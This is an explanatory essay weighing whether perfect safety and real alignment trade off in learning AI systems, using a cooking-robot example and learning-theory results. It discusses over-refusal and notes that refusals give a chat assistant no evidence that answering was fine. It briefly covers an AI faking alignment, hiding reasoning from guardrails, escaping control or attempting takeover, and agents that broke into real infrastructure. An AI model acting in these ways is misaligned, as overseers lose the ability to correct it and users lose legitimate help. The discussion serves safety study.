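# Can a learning system be perfectly safe and truly aligned, or does one cost the other?

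## The claim that a system which never errs cannot become aligned

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial systems that pursue what the people they serve want, even in situations the builders didn't plan for. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Modern systems learn most of their behaviour as engineers repeatedly adjust them according to how well they perform. AI safety is the related problem of keeping such systems from doing serious harm, including while they are still learning.

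A system that pursues what people want should also do them less harm. But one argument is that a system that is never allowed to err can't become aligned, because it has to make errors to learn what people want. The opposing view is that good oversight can supply the same information without the damage.

### The basic terms, in one kitchen

Suppose a family buys a cooking robot that comes with thousands of recipes but no information about the family. After each meal, the family gives the robot a *reward*, a score from one to ten for what it just did. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as what to cook given the food in the fridge and the people at the table. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy after each score so that actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards become less likely. *Exploration* is when the robot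 cooks an unfamiliar dish partly to find out how it will score.

*Feedback* is broader than reward. It includes any information about whether an action was right, such as a score, a grimace or the label on a jar.

A *mistake* is an action worse than the one the overseer (here, the parents) would have chosen. Oversalting the soup is a harmless mistake. A *catastrophe* is a mistake that nobody can repair or make up for later, such as serving peanut sauce to a child with a severe allergy. *Perfect safety* means no catastrophe at any time, including while the robot is learning. A stricter reading allows the robot no mistakes at all, not even oversalting the soup, and the difference between this and the ordinary reading is important.

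The robot is aligned if it cooks what the family wants, including when guests arrive with needs that no past score reflects. High scores are evidence of alignment but don't prove it, because a robot that had learned to please whichever child holds the scoring pad would also get high scores.

### The argument, step by step

*Alignment Is a Learning Property, Not a Specification*, an unsigned essay in the newspaper Upstate Weekly News, gives the plainest version of the claim, that perfect safety and real alignment "are in tension" because a system that can never make mistakes can never learn from them. The writer criticizes guardrails, which are fixed rules or filters that block certain outputs. The writer grants that guardrails reduce short-term risk, but argues that they teach a system where the boundary is without teaching it why the boundary is there. In a situation the rules don't cover,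 the system can then only guess, extrapolate or refuse.

The essay lists several ways for this to go wrong later. The system fails under novelty. Or it learns to hide the reasoning that would trigger a guardrail, and its developers take the resulting compliance for alignment. Or it stays locked into an early notion of what people want after that notion has proved incomplete. Meanwhile users who find the official tool too rigid move to unguarded ones, where the builders cannot see what happens. The writer supports none of this with an experiment or a documented case, so the essay has to stand on its reasoning. Set out as premises, the reasoning is this:

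1. Nobody can write alignment down completely in advance, so a system has to learn it.
2. Learning needs feedback.
3. The feedback that teaches comes from the system's own mistakes, and those mistakes must cost something.
4. Perfect safety forbids mistakes.
5. Therefore a perfectly safe system cannot become aligned, or stay aligned as the world changes.

Premise 1 is fair, at least for the part of alignment that concerns situations nobody foresaw. For foreseen ones, the parents can write down a rule such as "no peanuts". Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which appears in the essay in a strong form: labelled examples and curated feedback are not enough, and learning stops once someone removes the consequences.

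As stated, the claim that a system which never errs cannot become aligned is false, because a system can also learn from its successes, and often learns more from them than from its errors. Suppose exactly one of ten soups is the family's favourite, and the robot considers each equally likely. If it cooks the favourite and is told so, it knows the answer and has gained log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. If it cooks a different soup and is told so, nine candidates remain, and it has gained log₂ (10/9), or about 0.15 bits.

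The premise is partly right, though. A robot that cooks only the dishes it already knows the family likes learns nothing new from cooking them. To learn from its own actions, it has to do things whose outcome it cannot predict, and some of those will turn out badly. So a learner of this kind has to risk mistakes, which is a weaker requirement than having to make them and much easier to defend. Under this weaker requirement, learning conflicts with perfect safety only when an action could cause a catastrophe and the learner has no other way to find out what would happen.

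The larger problem is that "mistake" means different things in premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 requires mistakes like oversalting the soup, while perfect safety rules out mistakes like serving peanuts. The robot could oversalt the soup every night for a month and learn a great deal about the family's taste while remaining perfectly safe. Premise 4 holds only if perfect safety means making no mistakes at all, and few people who ask for safe AI are asking for that.

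The writer partly recognizes this. The essay concedes that where a single error is catastrophic, constraint without learning "might be the only defensible position", though the system would lose the ability to understand why the constraints matter. A sequel, Upstate Weekly News' *Alignment Is a Practice, Not a State*, recommends systems with enough slack that a surprise does not immediately trigger a catastrophe, and decisions that people can reverse. Near its end, the first essay also warns against any system that cannot "safely learn from its own mistakes". That warning largely grants the point, because if a system can learn safely from mistakes, safety and learning are not opposites, and the question becomes how to limit the harm from those mistakes.

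The weakness of that arrangement is that somebody must be able to tell a minor mistake from a catastrophe beforehand. A robot with no information about the allergy would treat peanut sauce like any other sauce.

The argument also fails to distinguish errors in training from errors in use. A manufacturer can let the robot practise in a test kitchen where nobody eats the food. The robot can still learn from its errors there, because reinforcement learning changes the policy according to the reward, and a low score has the same effect whether or not anyone fell ill. The essay would probably reply that errors without real consequences teach nothing, but this overlooks how the policy is updated. A sound objection is that the test kitchen may not resemble the home. If there are no children in it, for example, the robot learns nothing about children. The test kitchen must also stay sealed, which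 can't be taken for granted. The agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident that Großmann cites broke into real infrastructure while working on a task they had found impossible.

A learner can learn what to avoid without making the error itself. A human cook can learn about allergies without poisoning anyone, by reading about a restaurant that did, checking the label or asking the parents. There is a separate body of theory on learners that ask for help. The essay switches between the system's learning and the builders' learning without distinguishing them. Several of its recommendations concern only the builders, such as making it someone's job at the company to ask why the system did what it did. If the builders learn from an incident and then change the system, the system has been corrected, whether or not it could learn by itself while in use.

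With these repairs, the argument is narrower and worth considering. A learning system must give up some alignment to be perfectly safe when some of what people want can be learned only by acting, some of those actions could be catastrophic, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Whether all three conditions hold depends on the system and its surroundings.

### Errors that leave nobody to learn from them

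The essay's writer fears that a system will make too few errors to learn from, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, fears an error that leaves nobody alive to learn from it. His *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers from June 2022 hosted on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) site, centers on what he calls the first critical try. This is the first time anyone operates a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is unaligned. He grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but says that past that point they can no longer learn from sufficiently catastrophic errors.

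Nobody can train a lethally dangerous system by running it, observing whether its outputs kill the operators, and assigning a low reward if they do. Training has to take place at a level of capability where even an unaligned system is harmless, and the resulting alignment has to carry over to a level where an unaligned system would be dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that it will, because some problems may not appear at the safe level at all. His example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If we guess that this problem is about the median in order of appearance, then around half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. That figure follows from the guess and is not a measurement, but the concern that some problems will appear only at dangerous levels does not depend on it.

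The essay links learning to the harm errors cause, but an error that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it, so forbidding such errors prevents no learning. This is a stronger objection to premise 3 than the soups were. It also weakens the suggestion that a system could make only minor mistakes and learn from those. Minor mistakes happen in safe situations, and what the system learns from them may apply only there.

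*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, May 2026) restates the argument with examples from engineering (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It recounts the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions. The Viking 1 lander is more instructive about feedback, because its engineers had designed it to receive software updates by radio so that they could fix mistakes after launch. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers could no longer send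 the lander an update to correct the error.

Both losses were catastrophes for the mission but not for humanity. Engineers could study what went wrong and build the next probe differently, so people who survive an irreparable error can still learn from it. Yudkowsky claims that with superintelligence, no one would survive such an error to learn from it, and no harmless rehearsal is possible. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't reveal whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they know how much is at stake each time.

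Critics have read Yudkowsky as saying that nothing can be learned before the first critical try. The discussion under *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who charged that Yudkowsky often equivocates between having to get alignment right on that try and being unable to learn anything from earlier experiments. One defender answered that the question had always been whether people learn *enough*. The 2022 text better supports the defender, since its passage on the first critical try allows for learning from weaker systems. Probably the most useful remark came from another participant, who said that the disagreement is about how much carries over from safe systems to dangerous ones, and that analogies with space probes cannot be used to determine that amount.

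Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the moment when AIs first have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison learns nothing from the failure. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is therefore alarming only if failure is also reasonably likely. People also still learn from failures that are not final, for example by catching an AI in an attempt to take over.

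In a later essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs. They need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, meaning situations in which it really could escape human control, and they cannot try those out to see. By itself the leap need not be hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. With AI, several things make it harder:

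- Developers may be unable to judge whether behaviour is good even on safe inputs, for instance whether a system is being honest.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away.
- Some harmless tests are out of reach. Nobody can show a system a world in which someone has genuinely cured cancer.
- The system may work against the tests.
- Nobody understands its internal workings well.

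The supply of safe inputs also shrinks as systems grow more capable, because a system skilled at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations. Against this, Carlsmith points to how much testing AI permits. Researchers can run a system through an enormous variety of safe situations at computer speed, find the ones where it misbehaves, and vary them until they know what triggers the behaviour, which no one can do with a human being. These tests safely supply most of the errors that the essay's argument requires.

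Each more powerful system brings a further leap that also allows no failure, so passing one leap is not enough. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post worked out the arithmetic. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the chances of catastrophe at successive tries, each independent of the others and below one. The chance of never having a catastrophe is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and over an endless series this stays above zero only if the sum of all the p's is finite. A steady risk of 1% leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred tries, and none in the long run. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also lead to certain failure in the end, although each try is safer than the one before. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave a one-half chance of never having a catastrophe. Long-run safety therefore requires the risk to fall fast, and it is hard to see what could make it do so except learning between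 tries. This reverses the essay's opposition, since a developer who learned nothing would not stay safe either.

### A trade-off is not an impossibility

The arguments so far concern a trade-off between safety and alignment. Großmann argues instead that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, whatever they are willing to give up. One reason is that human values conflict and change, so they don't fix a single target. Another is computational. Großmann cites a proof that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property, over every input it might receive, is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks (no known method does it efficiently in all cases) and undecidable for systems as expressive as a general computer (no method does it in all cases). These are worst-case results about certification. A system could still meet narrow goals under restricted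 conditions, as Großmann accepts, or be aligned although nobody can prove it. The results also give no reason to relax safety, because if no concession can secure the guarantee, there is no point in accepting accidents to get it. Yudkowsky is pessimistic but does not make the impossibility claim. He writes that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, nothing on his list would be beyond human science.

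### The reply from oversight

The main reply to the trade-off is oversight, which lets the system make mistakes but has people or other systems notice and correct them before they become catastrophes. *Putting up Bumpers*, a post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares this to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The beginner still sees where a bad throw goes, and a system overseen this way can likewise still learn from its mistakes. The post proposes that developers who cannot be sure their model is aligned give top priority to safeguards that let them change course if they have built or released a misaligned one. Viking 1 had a safeguard of this kind too, and the reply is only as strong as the chance that the means of correction survive the mistake.

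## A learner that must guess and a learner that may say "I don't know"

Researchers can use learning theory to test the premise that feedback has to come from mistakes, because its models let them count mistakes and questions separately. In the simplest models, a learner sees one case at a time and must answer yes or no to each. A single fixed rule determines the right answers, and the learner has a list of candidate rules that includes it.

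Suppose the cooking robot has to find out how much chilli the family can stand. Every dish has a heat level from 1 to 1,023, and the family will eat anything up to some limit. The limit could be any whole number from 0 to 1,023, so there are 1,024 candidate rules. For each dish, the robot has to say whether it is too hot.

### At most ten mistakes

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed what became known as the *mistake-bound model*. There is no separate training period. In each round the learner sees a case, answers, and hears whether it was right. With only two possible answers, this feedback also reveals the correct one. An adversary may choose the cases and their order to cause as many mistakes as possible. A mistake bound is a number of mistakes that the learner will never exceed, whatever the adversary chooses.

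The *halving algorithm* achieves a good bound in three steps:

1. Keep a list of all the rules that agree with every correct answer so far.
2. When a new case arrives, give the answer that most rules on the list support.
3. After hearing the correct answer, strike off every rule that disagrees with it.

Whenever the majority is wrong, the robot removes at least half of the rules from its list. Ten mistakes would reduce 1,024 rules to one, which must be the right one because it never disagrees with a correct answer. The robot therefore makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes, however many dishes it judges. An adversary can force all ten on any robot that doesn't randomise by always picking a dish in the middle of the remaining limits and declaring the robot's answer wrong.

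For other lists the adversary can force fewer mistakes, and the *Littlestone dimension* measures how many. It is defined using trees with a case at each fork, a "yes" branch and a "no" branch below it, and the same number of forks on every path from top to bottom. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path agrees with at least one rule on the list. An adversary who walks down this tree, always taking the branch that contradicts the learner, forces one mistake per fork. Littlestone proved that a refinement of the halving algorithm never makes more mistakes than the dimension, which is therefore the best possible bound for a learner that doesn't randomise.

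The chilli rules have dimension 10. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients triggers a child's allergy. A robot that answers "harmless" every time until it is wrong makes only one mistake, and the dimension is 1. But that mistake is calling the peanut sauce harmless. By this measure, the allergy is ten times easier to learn than the chilli rules, because poisoning the child and overspicing a curry each count as one mistake.

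A mistake bound also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one familiar case for as long as it likes before introducing new ones. A long run without mistakes is therefore no evidence that the learner has made its last one.

### Declining to answer

jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, argued that standard learning theory gives bounds too weak for situations where one wrong prediction can be catastrophic. The recommendation was to design predictors that either predict reliably or indicate when they might be unreliable.

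Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) had already introduced a model of this kind in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner may answer "I don't know" and then observe the correct answer, but if it gives a wrong answer, the whole run counts as a failure. The theory bounds the number of "I don't know" answers rather than the number of mistakes.

Their enumeration algorithm keeps the same list as the halving algorithm but answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", observes the correct answer, and removes the rules that got it wrong. Since the rules disagreed, this removes at least one each time, so 1,024 rules allow at most 1,023 "don't know" answers. The chilli adversary can force all 1,023 by presenting heat 1, then heat 2, then heat 3, and so on, and reporting each time that the family could eat the dish, because each report eliminates only one limit.

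Suppose all 1,024 limits are still possible, and the family can eat a dish with heat 512. The robot can then rule out limits 0 to 511, whether it had said "fine", "too hot" or "I don't know", because all the information is in the correct answer. Premise 3 is therefore false in this setting, since a learner can replace every mistake with a question. The halving algorithm still makes at most ten mistakes if it revises its list only after mistakes, but it then discards what it could have learned from its correct guesses.

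However, the learner may have to say "I don't know" many times. How many depends more on the list of possible rules than on the number of situations. Li and colleagues describe a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs at most 89 "I don't know" answers to predict every fight. Even when the list is infinite, a few may be enough. If the task is to state the distance to a hidden point on a plane, three suffice, because each distance the learner is then told places the point on a circle, and three circles whose centres don't lie on one line meet in at most one point.

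A learner needs more questions when the answers are noisy. If it could directly observe the probability that a biased coin lands heads, it would need only one question. If it can only observe tosses, the bound on the number of tosses is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For an error of at most five percentage points and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 1,060 tosses. The bound grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so with noisy answers a learner can make failure unlikely but can't rule it out.

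### What one permitted mistake is worth

Between ten mistakes with no questions and 1,023 questions with no mistakes there are intermediate options. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed that a learner with |H| candidate rules and k permitted mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

"don't know" answers. For one permitted mistake and 1,024 rules, this is 2 × √1,024 = 64.

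The learner decides whether to answer by counting the rules that support the minority answer. If there are at least 32, it declines. Whichever answer is correct, at least 32 rules are then eliminated, so this can happen at most 32 times. If there are fewer than 32, the learner risks giving the majority answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 32 rules remain, and the learner can switch to answering only when they all agree, which means declining fewer than 32 more times.

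If the learner may make two mistakes, the bound is 3 × 1,024^(1/3), or about 30. The threshold now starts at about 102 rules, so the learner declines at most ten times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves at most about 100 rules, which the one-mistake method can handle with about 20 more questions.

| Mistakes permitted, with 1,024 rules | "Don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
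| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 |

A slightly better method adjusts the threshold as the list shrinks, which lowers the figure for one mistake to about 45. Sayedi and colleagues connect this to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to try every floor in turn, but a second egg lets them skip floors until the first one breaks.

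Under the simple bounds, permitting one mistake saves 959 questions, and permitting a second saves only 34 more. Permitting one is therefore worthwhile if a mistake is less bad than asking 959 questions, and permitting a second is worthwhile if a mistake is less bad than asking 34. An overspiced curry is probably less bad than 959 questions, but no number of saved questions would justify a mistake about the peanut sauce. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" learning in the same terms, as the case where a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty and declining to answer carries a finite one.

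These results assume that the right rule is on the list. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) worked out the exact trade-off under that assumption, then studied the case where the correct answers follow some rule on the list with at most l exceptions. For some lists, any learner that declines only finitely often can then be forced to make at least l mistakes. If the family has a heat limit but makes an exception for grandmother's curry, the robot may be unable to foresee the exception, and all the rules on its list may give the same wrong answer. This is a serious limitation for alignment, since nobody can be sure that a list drawn up in advance contains what people want.

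### A learner whose mistakes are all harmless

Another result from Sayedi and colleagues bears more directly on safety, although they present it as a way to save computation. Suppose the child is allergic to some unknown subset of ten ingredients, which again gives 1,024 possibilities. A dish is dangerous if it contains at least one allergen.

The robot sorts the ingredients into dangerous, harmless and unknown. It rejects any dish with a known allergen and accepts any dish made only of harmless ingredients. If a dish has exactly one unknown ingredient and no known allergen, the robot says "I don't know" and learns from the answer whether that ingredient is dangerous. If a dish has two or more unknown ingredients, the robot rejects it as dangerous. If the dish turns out to be safe, all its unknown ingredients must be harmless, so the robot can reclassify at least two at once.

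Each question settles one ingredient and each mistake settles at least two. If the robot makes M mistakes, it therefore asks at most 10 − 2M questions, and M can't exceed five. The robot accepts a dish only when it has established that every ingredient is harmless, so it never calls a dangerous dish safe, and all of its mistakes are needless rejections.

This robot is perfectly safe in the ordinary sense, though not in the stricter one. It still learns to judge dishes correctly, with at most ten mistakes and questions combined, so safety does not always prevent learning. But this result depends on someone telling the robot when a dish it rejected would have been fine.

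### Apples that nobody tastes

So far, the learner has found out the correct answer whether it guessed or declined. Learning theorists call this *full feedback*. Under *partial feedback*, what the learner finds out depends on what it does. In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) studied a learner that inspects each apple and accepts or rejects it, but finds out whether the apple was good only if it accepts.

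If the allergy robot rejects a dish with two unknown ingredients, nobody eats the dish, and the robot never finds out that it was harmless. It can reject the same dish every evening for years, remaining perfectly safe but no longer learning what the child can eat. The essay in Upstate Weekly News is partly right about this, although the robot needs the correct answer rather than an accident.

Real systems have the same problem. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions spam filters, whose users often don't check blocked messages, and predictions of reoffending. If a prediction keeps someone in prison, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Similarly, when a chat assistant refuses a harmless request, the refusal gives it no evidence that answering would have been fine.

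Li and colleagues observe that in apple tasting, asking for information and predicting a particular outcome are the same act. Suppose only one of 1,024 kinds of apple is good. A learner that can ask needs at most 1,023 questions to find it. A learner that can only taste may have to eat 1,023 bad apples to learn the same thing, and each of those is a mistake.

If the list of kinds is endless, tasting every kind once is no longer an option. Helmbold and colleagues found a general way to convert a full-feedback learner into an apple taster. Suppose the original learner makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. Over T apples, the converted learner makes on average at most

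M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

mistakes. One can see where the square root comes from by letting the learner taste each apple it would have rejected with a small probability p. The extra tastes cost at most about pT bad apples. Each wrong rejection now takes about 1/p attempts to discover, which costs M₋/p good apples. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), and it then equals 2√(T · M₋).

With full feedback, a learner looking for the only good kind can reject everything until it hears that it was wrong, so it makes one mistake. With apple-tasting feedback and 10,000 apples, the formula gives a p of 1% and a limit of 200 mistakes on average, about half from eating bad apples and half from throwing away good ones. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable learner that makes no random choices, and its mistake bound also grows roughly as the square root of T.

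Raman and colleagues proved that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. When some rule on the list is exactly right, the smallest achievable number of mistakes under full feedback either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. In apple tasting, it can also grow in proportion to √T, as it does for the list with one good kind among infinitely many. If instead all kinds but one are good, the learner can accept everything and make a single mistake. Both lists have Littlestone dimension 1, so this dimension, which predicts the number of mistakes under full feedback, doesn't show which list leads to more mistakes in apple tasting.

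The asymmetry is a concern for safety because on the easy list, the learner should try every apple, and its single mistake is eating the bad one. If that apple is poisonous, the learner with the best mistake bound is certain to eat it the first time it comes up.

Learning theorists usually count √T growth as success. They measure *regret*, the gap between what a learner achieved and what a reference policy would have, and require the average regret per round to approach zero. If a learner makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in a million, its error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% even though the total rises. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that this standard assumes no mistake is catastrophic.

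Letting the learner choose which apple to judge next helps with some lists. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, compare this to a company that reads all its applications and then decides whom to interview, learning as it goes which features of an application are desirable. They found that, for n apples and a list that contains the right rule, the number of mistakes either stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n. The logarithmic rate is new. But for the list with one good kind among infinitely many, mistakes still grow roughly as √n, because choosing the order doesn't reveal anything about an apple the learner doesn't taste.

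It helps the learner more if someone gives it the answer when it declines. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies this setting, which is the reverse of apple tasting because the learner gets feedback by declining, and also avoids mistakes that way. One example is a medical system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor and receives the diagnosis. A spam filter could get closer to this setting if someone regularly checked a sample of the blocked messages.

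A learner that recognises its own ignorance but has no one to ask must still decide how to act. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who repeatedly crosses a small road network and observes each road's cost only by using it. The traveller starts with the middle route, which costs 13, and from what it has seen estimates that the top route costs 14. The top route actually costs 12, but the traveller never finds out because it keeps taking the middle route, where its prediction is correct. A traveller that "knows what it knows" recognises that the top route contains a kind of road whose cost it cannot infer. It provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the route and finds that it costs less. The optimistic assumption works because the worst outcome is one high-cost trip, after which the traveller can start again.

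## An agent alone in a world with irreversible actions

The traveller in the road network could recover from a bad guess. Safety and learning conflict much more sharply when a bad choice can't be undone and the agent has nobody to ask, as in a small problem called "Heaven or Hell."

### Two unmarked doors

An agent stands in a hallway with two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives 1 point per step, the other to a room that gives 0, and neither room has an exit. The agent can also stay in the hallway, which gives 0.3 points per step. The run lasts 1,000 steps.

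An informed agent knows which door is which and earns 1,000 points. An explorer picks a door at random and earns either 1,000 or nothing. An abstainer stays in the hallway and earns 300. Regret here is how many fewer points an agent earns than the informed agent.

| Agent | Average points | Average regret | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Explorer | 500 | 500 | 50% |
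| Abstainer | 300 | 700 | 0 |

A cleverer strategy doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about the doors by standing in the hallway. If it waits k steps before choosing, its average falls to 500 − 0.2k points. If it enters a door at the start with probability q and otherwise stays put, it averages 300 + 200q points and has a q/2 chance of catastrophe, so each percentage point of risk raises its average by four points. No uninformed strategy averages more than half a point per step, so average regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

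This world meets all three conditions of the narrowed argument in the first section. The agent can find the good room only by acting, one of the actions is catastrophic, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A perfectly safe agent scores 200 points less on average than one that gambles, and 700 less than one told in advance which room is good.

The abstainer may still be aligned. If the people it serves would rather have a guaranteed 300 points than toss a coin for 1,000, they want it to stay in the hallway, though they would be better off if it knew more.

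### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a result related to "Heaven or Hell" that holds for a very wide range of worlds. Their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after every action. Its world can be any with computable probabilities, including worlds with traps or rules that change over time. The *value* of a policy at a given moment is a weighted average of the rewards still to come.

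An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard is lenient because it ignores value the agent has already made unreachable. An explorer that has entered the zero room still meets it, since no policy could get any reward there. The abstainer fails it because the good door is still available and would give more reward.

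Even this lenient standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that for an asymptotically optimal agent in a world that satisfies one assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

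Cohen and colleagues call that loss incapacitation. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital, where staff worry about pens because anyone with ordinary freedom of action can harm themselves.

To prove this, suppose an agent keeps passing a cliff and never jumps. Now imagine a second world that is identical until the agent jumps, after which every reward is 1. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never jumps in the second either. There it passes up perfect rewards every time it walks by the cliff, so the gap between its value and the best value never closes. An asymptotically optimal agent must close that gap in every computable world, including this one, so it has to jump.

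If the agent survives, the argument applies again, because there is a computable world in which the second jump leads to perfect rewards, and another in which the third does. So the agent must keep jumping for as long as it keeps coming back to the cliff.

The second step uses the same arithmetic as a steady risk over repeated critical tries. If each jump destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

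The assumption, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true world has a value approaching 1. Such a value would mean near-perfect rewards forever. Without this assumption the first step fails, because an agent that already receives perfect rewards loses nothing by ignoring the cliff.

"Heaven or Hell" violates the assumption, since the good room gives a reward of 1. If the room gave 0.9 instead, the assumption would hold, and an agent inside would have to keep trying everything the room allowed in case something gave more. Reaching the zero room would have become inaccessible, but the agent would still receive 0.9 per step. Losing access to a disaster is therefore not always bad for the agent, but it is bad when the agent also loses the ability to do anything useful.

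Cohen and colleagues also considered a weaker standard, under which the gap has to vanish only on average over time. This supports the slightly weaker conclusion that either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time. They add that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even in worlds that contain a heaven.

### Whether an aligned agent needs to be optimal in this sense

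The result depends heavily on the requirement that the agent do well in *every* computable world. Such an agent can't dismiss a world where jumping off a cliff leads to endless bliss. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Most people accept that kind of uncertainty.

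An asymptotically optimal cooking robot would have to keep serving peanut sauce to the family's allergic child, in case the next serving turned out very well. No parent wants that, so a robot with this guarantee would be misaligned. The theorem is therefore a reason to give up asymptotic optimality, and in this case the family would lose nothing they value by doing so.

An agent can instead weigh each possible world by how likely it is. AIXI, an idealised agent that does this for all computable worlds and maximises its expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show how this happens with a simpler agent that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action always giving 0 and a 25% probability to it giving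 1 from the start, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step.

Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and going back to the other if it fails, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. Suppose instead that it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now about 99% sure that the action will never pay. Another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the certain 0.5 from then on.

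If the uncertain action starts yielding reward at step 200, the agent will never find out. The Upstate Weekly News essay warned of this kind of lock-in. The agent is also only as safe as its initial beliefs. If it started out thinking that cliffs probably lead to bliss, it would jump. Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, but an agent without a mentor has to rely on what it knew at the start.

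### What it helps to know at the start

The agent in "Heaven or Hell" does much better if it can gather a little information before choosing a door. Suppose it can listen at the doors, each step spent listening still gives a reward of 0.3, and each listen independently points to the good door 80% of the time. The agent listens until one door is ahead by five hints, which makes the odds 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that this is the good door. This takes about eight steps on average. The agent then scores about 993 points on average, and its chance of catastrophe falls from 50% to 0.1%.

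The agent had to know beforehand that listening was safe and that the sounds were related to the rooms. With that knowledge, it could learn about a dangerous action by taking a harmless one. It still couldn't reduce the risk to exactly zero, because the sounds were noisy evidence.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety as being able to get home. They had in mind learners such as a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter close to the ground, or a skier who stays out of a valley that has no lift. The agent starts with probabilities for the ways its world might work. A plan counts as safe at level δ if, when somebody recalls the agent at a random moment, a return plan gets it home with probability at least δ.

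An agent may have a way home and still be unable to choose it, because it can't tell which world it is in. In one of their examples, the route back runs through one place in half of the possible worlds and through another place in the other half. A designer can't simply list forbidden actions either, because the same action can belong both to a plan that gets home with 80% probability and to a plan that certainly ends in a trap.

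Deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. Plans that meet it are safe under the agent's beliefs, but it also excludes some safe plans, so the agent may explore less well than it could. They used the method to explore grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares.

However, returnability is not quite what people want from safety, because some irreversible actions are worth taking. Neither room in "Heaven or Hell" has an exit, so at any demanding safety level this agent would have to stay in the hallway even if it knew which door was good.

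### Widening the set of safe actions

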